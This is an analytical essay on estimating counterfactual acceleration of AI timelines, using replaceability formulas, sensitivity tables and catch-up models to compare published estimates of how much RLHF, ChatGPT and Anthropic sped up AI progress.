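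The share has to measure contributions rather than the number of researchers, for the reason Barnes gave. If 1% of researchers supply 20% of the effort, measuring contributions raises the estimate from 0.6 months to 14.2 months.

The choice of β matters nearly as much. For a group that supplies 20% of the effort and is not replaced, the estimated shift in timelines is 6.9 months if β = 0.25 and 30 months if β = 1. If progress is limited mostly by chips, β for researchers should be low. But then a laboratory's share of the effort should include its chips, which make up a much larger share of the world's total than its staff do.

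The formula also assumes that progress is smooth and that anyone can add to it, so it suits a crowded field where many people make small improvements. It works much less well for a single idea that only one person was going to have, because the delay then depends on how long the field would have waited for the idea, however small a share of the effort went into it. The value of r also takes time to rise. If replacements need three years to become useful, r is close to zero during that time, even if it later reaches 1.

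### Why individual estimates do not add up

Suppose 100 researchers together supply 20% of the effort in a field, in equal amounts, and 20 other people who are just as good would take their jobs. If any one of the 100 leaves while the others stay, one of those 20 takes over, so r is 1 and the delay is zero. The individual effects of all 100 therefore add up to zero.

If all 100 leave together, the 20 outsiders can fill only a fifth of the places, so r is 0.2 and the formula gives a delay of 10.9 months. The 100 separate estimates were all correct, but they were all based on the same 20 outsiders being available.

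Diminishing returns alone cause a much smaller discrepancy. If there were no outsiders, removing the 100 researchers one at a time and adding up the delays would give 12.0 months, compared with 14.2 months for removing them all at once. Most of the gap in the first example comes from the shortage of replacements.

Adding up each person's contribution can also give too large a total, as with the two co-founders who each get credit for the whole company. The total is also too large when researchers attract others into a field, as the émigré chemists did.

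Studies of lost scientists fit this pattern. When individual biologists died, outsiders were sustaining their fields within about five years. When German universities dismissed many scientists at once, including 17% of all chemistry professors and lecturers, the departments that lost them never fully recovered. The two cases differ in many other ways, since Nazi rule harmed German science even where nobody lost a job, and the first case concerns fields while the second concerns departments. But a department that needed a new chemist in 1934 had to hire just after many of the best candidates had been forced out of the country's universities.

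Irving, Christiano and Leike could replace each other at OpenAI because all three belonged to the safety community. Without that whole community, only outsiders could have filled their places, and Christiano recalled little interest in RLHF among outsiders in 2017.

80,000 Hours raised this problem in its early article on banking, warning that if everyone assumes somebody else will do a harmful job, they may produce a result they would all have agreed to avoid. Someone deciding whether to join an AI laboratory can reasonably use the estimate for one person, but an organisation that gives the same career advice to thousands of readers needs the estimate for the group. Its advice may change the decisions of many of the people who would otherwise have replaced each other.

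## How the estimate changes with the assumptions

The base case estimate is 1.2 months, but reasonable changes to the inputs give anything from a few days to more than a year and a half. The base case assumes that there are five rivals (k), that each has a 0.2 chance per year (h) of producing the result, and that a tenth of the delay (p) carries through to the final outcome. The table changes one input at a time, then all three together.

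| What changes | k | h | p | Average wait | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 12 months | 1.2 months |
| More rivals | 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 6 months | 0.6 months |
| Fewer rivals | 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 20 months | 2.0 months |
| Quicker rivals | 5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 6 months | 0.6 months |
| Slower rivals | 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 24 months | 2.4 months |
| Lower pass-through | 5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 12 months | 0.6 months |
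| Higher pass-through | 5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 12 months | 6.0 months |
| Everything favours a small effect | 10 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 3 months | 0.15 months |
| Everything favours a large effect | 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 40 months | 20 months |

The largest estimate, 20 months, is about 130 times the smallest, which is under five days. Either extreme could be realistic. Nine other developers matched GPT-5 within a year, so ten rivals is a fair guess for a technique that companies want today. For RLHF on language models in 2018, even three rivals may be too many.

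Doubling k or h halves the acceleration, and doubling p doubles it, so the most uncertain input moves the result most. In this table that is p, which varies tenfold, while h varies by a factor of 4 and k by a factor of 3.3. If we learned the true value of p, the gap between the extremes would shrink from 130-fold to 13-fold. Learning k would only shrink it to 40-fold.

But k and h affect the estimate only through the rediscovery rate λ, and some people's uncertainty about λ is far wider than the range in this table. Clancy's 2–3% a year for ordinary papers and the 2 a year that would suit a crowded race differ by a factor of almost 100. Anyone who finds both rates plausible would gain more from a better estimate of λ than from a better estimate of p.

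The inputs also tend to be correlated. A crowded field has more rivals, they work harder, and they are more likely to find a substitute in the meantime, which lowers p. A very small acceleration is therefore more likely than it would be if the three inputs were independent. But a long wait often goes with a low p too, because nobody hurries to produce something that has no use yet. With three slow rivals and p at 0.05, the acceleration is 2 months instead of 20.

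A rising rate also narrows the range. If λ starts at the values in the table but doubles every year, the base case falls from 1.2 to 0.8 months and the largest figure from 20 months to less than 9. The smallest figure hardly changes, since a three-month wait leaves little time for the rate to grow.

### How the field makes up lost time

A delay in one result delays the final outcome by the same amount if everything that depends on that result starts late and then proceeds at its original speed. In AI, the later work would probably go faster, because computing power keeps growing during the delay.

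Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives an exact formula for this effect. The model covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. At full speed this takes 18 months. Computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so a laboratory's research capacity doubles every year. (These values come largely from the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and are not measurements.)

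If the laboratory stops all capability research for the first 12 months, it still has all the work to do when it resumes. That work requires 1.83 times the capacity it would have had over those 12 months. But the laboratory resumes with twice the capacity it had at the start, so the work takes 11.2 months instead of 18. Including the pause, it finishes 5.2 months late, and p is 0.44.

For a short delay, Gan's formula reduces to

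p ≈ 2<sup>−R/g</sup>

where R is the number of years left until the outcome and g is the number of years that research capacity takes to double. Each doubling between the delay and the end halves the damage. A p of 0.1 therefore corresponds to an outcome a little over three years away if capacity doubles every year, or almost seven years away if it doubles every two.

The full formula gives these delays to the final outcome after a 12-month stop:

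| Time left when the stop begins | Capacity doubles every year | Capacity doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 5.2 months | 7.6 months |
| 3 years | 2.0 months | 4.7 months |
| 5 years | 0.5 months | 2.4 months |
| 10 years | half a day | 2 weeks |

Only the 5.2-month figure uses the paper's own scenario. The others extend the model, some far beyond the 18 months Gan designed it for, and I would not trust the half-day figure at all. But the pattern matters for RLHF, because if computing power makes up for lost research in this way, work done in 2017 has a much lower pass-through than work done shortly before powerful AI arrives. Christiano's estimate of a few days for 2017–2020 would shrink to a few hours if powerful AI arrived nine years after the work and computing capacity doubled every two years.

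The same arithmetic applies to a rival trying to catch up. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion paper by Gan, a follower needs 12 months to catch up if the leader stops. After both have paused for 24 months while their computing power grew, the follower needs less than six months. Lengthening the full-speed period from 18 to 36 months barely changes that result.

These results depend on what people choose to do with the extra computing power. Gan also considers a laboratory that starts a year late and then deliberately keeps to the original pace. It needs only an eighth of its computing power for capability research, while the laboratory that started on time needed half. It can use the rest for safety research or customers, and it reaches every milestone exactly a year late, so p is 1. A competitive company would be unlikely to do this unless a rule required it.

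The answer also depends on the outcome. In the example with the 12-month stop, the first milestone after the stop comes 12 months late and the last only 5.2 months late. An estimate for "the first chatbot that the public notices" should therefore use a higher p than an estimate for AGI.

### Lost ideas and lost computing power

Removing a technique affects timelines differently from removing funding. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that the rate at which researchers improve algorithms depends on the computing power they have for experiments, and that improvements may get harder to find. In their model, when that computing power grows as fast as it has recently, any gap between algorithmic progress and its long-run path has a half-life of months.

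A one-off loss of algorithmic progress fades the same way. If the half-life were nine months and AGI were three years away, a sixteenth of the loss would remain when AGI arrived, and p would be about 0.06. RLHF as a technique fits this case fairly well if other improvements can partly replace it.

Slower growth in computing power causes a much longer delay in the same model. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, under which growth slows from about 2028, to forecast the "time horizon" of AI systems, meaning the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that the systems can complete. Systems that succeed half the time on month-long tasks would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. These dates are probably outdated, because the forecast started from a horizon that doubled every seven months, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*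 (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The contrast between months and years does not depend on the exact dates, but it requires computing power to be the main constraint, and the model fails if AI systems can speed up research without more chips.

This distinction supports Habryka's case for a large effect, which rests on the money that ChatGPT drew in. Much of that money went into chips and data centres. If it permanently raised the growth rate of computing power, the field would not make up for the loss of that money within months.

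Growth in computing power may also slow for reasons unrelated to any one product. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and deploying the result. Longer lead times would delay OpenAI's trillion-dollar cluster of chips from around 2030, the date on recent trends, to around 2035. Slower growth raises p for every kind of work because less new computing power is available to make up a delay. With three years left, p for a short delay rises from 0.13 to 0.35 if research capacity doubles every two years instead of every year.

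### Whether catch-up happens in practice

There is little historical evidence for the fast catch-up that the models predict. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a pause with an outside cause, followed by rapid growth back to the old trend. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports that the group found no good example.

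Land speed records came closest to returning to their earlier trend. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and did not properly resume until 1963. In the meantime, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, and once drivers could get them, they raised the record very quickly for two years. Even then, the record did not quite reach the prewar trend.

AI Impacts suggests several reasons why catch-up is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Investors and students lose interest in a technology that seems to have no future, and students are slow to return. Demand for the technology's inputs can also fall. Jet engines kept improving because aircraft needed them, regardless of what happened to racing cars. But AI is one of the largest markets for the chips it depends on, so slower progress in AI would probably mean slower progress in chips.

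AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* makes a similar point about researchers. Impressive systems draw more people into the field. Frightening ones may put people off, but the article argues that such feedback speeds up progress on balance. Without the impressive systems, fewer people would be available to catch up.

These are good reasons to doubt a pass-through of nearly zero, but they are weaker evidence about a single technique. According to *Cruxes for overhang*, a restriction on computing power leads to rapid progress later only if it ends suddenly and the field can largely get back to where it would have been. When RLHF is merely missing, there is no such restriction, so laboratories go on buying chips and training larger models, and can use the technique as soon as somebody finds it. A delay of a few weeks would also be too small to see on most of the graphs that AI Impacts examined.

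Guesses at the pass-through for the whole field tend to be around a half. In a 2023 debate about how far the safety community had sped up AGI by helping to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, one commenter supposed that the community had given the field a ten-year head start. The commenter expected that a world without that head start would still reach AGI less than four years after ours, so p would be below 0.4.

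The commenter reasoned that demand from video games would have kept funding better graphics chips. As computing became cheaper, more people could have tried building large models, until one of them persuaded investors. The late world would then have made the easy improvements much faster than ours did. The commenter allowed one exception, for the case where progress depended on a long series of insights, each needing the one before. Cheap chips would not have helped much then, and the late world would have taken about as long as ours.

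Others in the discussion gave higher estimates, including one of about five years. But even a participant who thought AGI arriving soon was far from overdetermined put the chance of a speed-up of more than a decade at only about 3%.

Christiano made a similar guess about a different history, in which somebody built GPT-3 in 2010. He wrote that the world might then have reached its 2023 level of AI capability in 2018. The ten-year head start would have shrunk to five years because developers would already have used up the easy improvements and been spending more on each model. He thought the world would probably have been better off in that history.

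Christiano also pointed out that a year now and a year close to the outcome are not equally useful for safety. Suppose some work takes away a year now, but slower progress later adds back half a year. The outcome arrives six months sooner, so p is 0.5. If a late year is twice as useful for safety as an early one, the loss and gain cancel out. In general, they cancel out when a late year is worth 1/(1 − p) early ones, which is about 1.1 at p = 0.1 and 10 at p = 0.9. Christiano thinks most of the safety community's work is less than a tenth as valuable as work done closer to the danger, so on his view an acceleration with a low p could easily do more good than harm.

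### What compounding can and cannot do

Conjecture expects early gains to compound, and the commenter who credited Anthropic with 3–5 months expected the same from AI systems that help to improve themselves. If so, a delay should grow by the end date. In Gan's model, more capable systems do speed up research. By the end of the period, research goes ten times as fast as at the beginning with the same computing power. But this feedback does not appear in the formula for p, because a late laboratory gets the same help from its models at each level of capability as one that was on time, so the feedback speeds up both.

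*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes feedback loops from self-sustaining acceleration, which people often confuse. A feedback loop exists whenever a system's output helps improve it later, and AI has long had such loops. Self-sustaining acceleration is a much stronger claim, because it requires AI systems to be able to make progress accelerate even when outside inputs, such as human labour or training compute, don't grow.

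If AI development became self-sustaining and outside inputs stayed constant, a world that reached the starting point a month late would go through the same steps exactly a month later, and p would be 1. Outside inputs would not have grown during that month to help it catch up. Compounding can therefore stop the field from making up a delay, but it does not lengthen the delay. Strong feedback also raises p by bringing the endpoint closer, which leaves outside inputs less time to grow.

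p can still be above 1 only if the late world has less money or fewer researchers for years afterwards. AI Impacts' reasons for doubting catch-up make that a serious possibility.

### An uncertain rate lengthens the average wait

Each case so far has used a single value of λ, but nobody knows the true value. Because the wait depends on 1/λ, calculating it from the average λ gives a different answer from averaging the waits over the possible values of λ.

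Suppose λ is equally likely to be 2 or 0.2 a year. The average wait is 6 months at the higher rate and 60 at the lower, so the mean wait is 33 months. Using the average rate of 1.1 would give 12/1.1, or about 11 months, a third as long. With p at 0.1, the acceleration is 3.3 months instead of the 1.1 implied by the average rate.

Most of the 33-month expected delay comes from the possibility that the rate is low. The median wait is just under 11 months. Someone who says "a rival would probably have done it within a year" and someone who says "the expected delay was almost three years" may therefore hold the same beliefs.

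The difference between the mean and median wait grows when an estimator allows a small chance of a very low rate. A 2% chance that λ is 0.01 adds 24 months to the mean but hardly moves the median. We can limit this tail if we have reason to think the wait would not have been very long. One participant in the 2023 discussion argued that, unless hardware stopped improving, computing would become cheap enough for someone to try today's methods within a decade. If that sets an upper limit of ten years, the mean falls from 33 months to about 29.

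Because λ is uncertain, the estimate should also change as time passes without a rival. After one such year, the chance that λ is the low rate, 0.2, rises from 50% to 86%, and the expected further wait rises from 33 months to 52. Habryka's point about the quiet years after GPT-3 relies on this reasoning, which assumes that the rate was not rising in the meantime.

If the harm is proportional to the time lost, the mean is the right figure for weighing harms against benefits. The median better describes what would probably have happened. Arguments about replaceability often mix the two. "Somebody else would have done it soon" is usually a claim about the median, while a critic who replies that the work might have taken many years is talking about the tail of the distribution.

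Even an estimator who knew λ exactly could not say how long a particular wait would have lasted. At a rate of 1 a year, 90% of waits would last between 19 days and three years.

The mean acceleration equals the mean wait times the mean pass-through only if the two are uncorrelated. If λ is still 2 or 0.2, but p is 0.15 when the rate is high and 0.05 when it is low, the mean acceleration is about 2 months instead of 3.3. Swapping the two values of p raises it to more than 4.5 months. Christiano's claim that people would have done RLHF "later when it mattered" is partly a claim that long waits go with a low p.

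### Multiplying three guesses

Multiplying the three most extreme values, as the last rows of the first table do, overstates the uncertainty if the inputs are independent, because three separate guesses are unlikely all to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose that each of three factors has a 90% range whose top is ten times its bottom, and that each follows a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms. The spread of a sum of three independent and equally uncertain terms is √3 times the spread of one, so the 90% range of the product covers a factor of

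10<sup>√3</sup> ≈ 54

This is far less than the 1,000 from multiplying the three ranges, but still large. With a median of 1.2 months, the range goes from about five days to almost nine months. The mean is about 2.5 months, twice the median.

The range is wider if the three guesses share a cause. Someone who thinks, as Christiano does, that "fundamentals matter more" will tend to assume many rivals, quick rivals and a low pass-through, while someone who sees history as "contingent and random" will tend to assume the opposite on all three. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the range is the full 1,000-fold. This may be why people often disagree much more about replaceability than about any single input.

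### What separates 1–4 weeks from 8–16

The dispute about ChatGPT is narrow by these standards. Multiplying Christiano's estimate of 1–2 weeks for the extra investment by Habryka's factor of 3–5 gives 3–10 weeks, while Habryka's own estimate was 8–16 weeks.

Habryka's 8–16 weeks is exactly eight times Christiano's 1–2. The multiplier explains a factor of 3–5, which leaves a factor of 1.6–2.7 that must come from other assumptions. There are several candidates:

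- *A small chance of a much worse race.* Habryka said that this was part of his estimate. If the ordinary effect is 6 weeks, a 10% chance of a 66-week effect doubles the mean to 12 weeks, while the median stays at about 6.
- *How investment turns into time.* With investment doubling every year and nothing else limiting progress, a 2–5% rise saves 1.5–3.7 weeks. Multiplying that by 3–5 gives 4–18 weeks, a range that already contains all of Habryka's. Christiano's 1–2 weeks seems to include a discount for other limits on progress, and Habryka may not have applied the same one.
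- *How long the extra money lasts.* Christiano put the effect at less than a week if the rise lasted for only one year. Habryka expected the money to raise total investment rather than displace other spending.
- *When the money would have come anyway.* Christiano's final figure allows for this. Habryka did not say how much he had subtracted for it.

The size of the AI industry is not on the list, because they both worked with Habryka's $200–500 billion.

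Most of the disagreement is probably about p, because replaceability could explain the whole gap only if Habryka assumed a much longer wait. If GPT-4 would have drawn the same attention 15 weeks later, a figure of 2 weeks from Christiano's range implies a p of 0.13. With the same p, an estimate of 8–16 weeks would require a wait of 60–120 weeks. Habryka never claimed that, without ChatGPT, nothing else would have had the same effect until some time between early 2024 and early 2025, and OpenAI already had GPT-4 almost ready.

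The person who defended careful laboratories in 2023 suggested that investment might follow the best visible systems. They also described the opposite possibility, that ChatGPT created so much excitement that only calendar time limited how fast money and talent could arrive. If so, nearly 15 weeks of investment would have been lost had the excitement started 15 weeks later. They guessed the truth lay between these extremes, and thought the same was true of revenue. Habryka's estimate requires something close to the calendar-time extreme, or a fat tail, while Christiano's fits something closer to the other extreme.

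### What an estimate should state

A reader can check an estimate of counterfactual acceleration only if it comes with five pieces of information:

- *The unit removed.* This may be a paper, a person, a laboratory or a whole community.
- *The rival assumed.* The estimator should name who would have done the work instead, and say whether that rival would have existed without the unit removed.
- *The range of λ.* A single value hides the low rates that dominate the mean. The range should also say whether the rate was rising.
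- *The pass-through.* This includes the final outcome in question, how far away it was, and what the estimator expects to make up the delay.
- *Whether the figure is a mean or a median.* With inputs this uncertain, the two can easily differ by a factor of two or three.

The published estimates leave out most of this:

| Estimate | Unit removed | Rival assumed | Mean or median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, a few days | His own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Not stated | Not stated |
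| Christiano, 1–4 weeks | The release of ChatGPT | Probably GPT-4 | Mean |
| Habryka, 8–16 weeks | ChatGPT | Not stated | Mean |
| Commenter, 3–5 months | Anthropic, over nine months | OpenAI, under less pressure | Not stated |

None of these estimates includes a range for λ. Only the commenter on Anthropic came close to stating a pass-through, by treating a product's head start as a lower bound on the acceleration, which amounts to assuming that p is at least 1. These were quick guesses in online discussions, but people have since repeated some of the figures without that context.

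A fuller estimate can be short. With the extremes of the first table as 90% ranges, it might read: "We remove one paper but leave its authors and every laboratory in place. The most likely replacement is another team that already trains large models. λ is between 0.3 and 4 a year, and p for AGI is between 0.05 and 0.5. If λ and p are independent and lognormal, the median for the average acceleration is 1.7 months, the mean is 3 months, and the 90% range is from nine days to ten months." A critic who thinks that the laboratories were not independent, or that chips would have made up for more of the delay, can change that input and recalculate.
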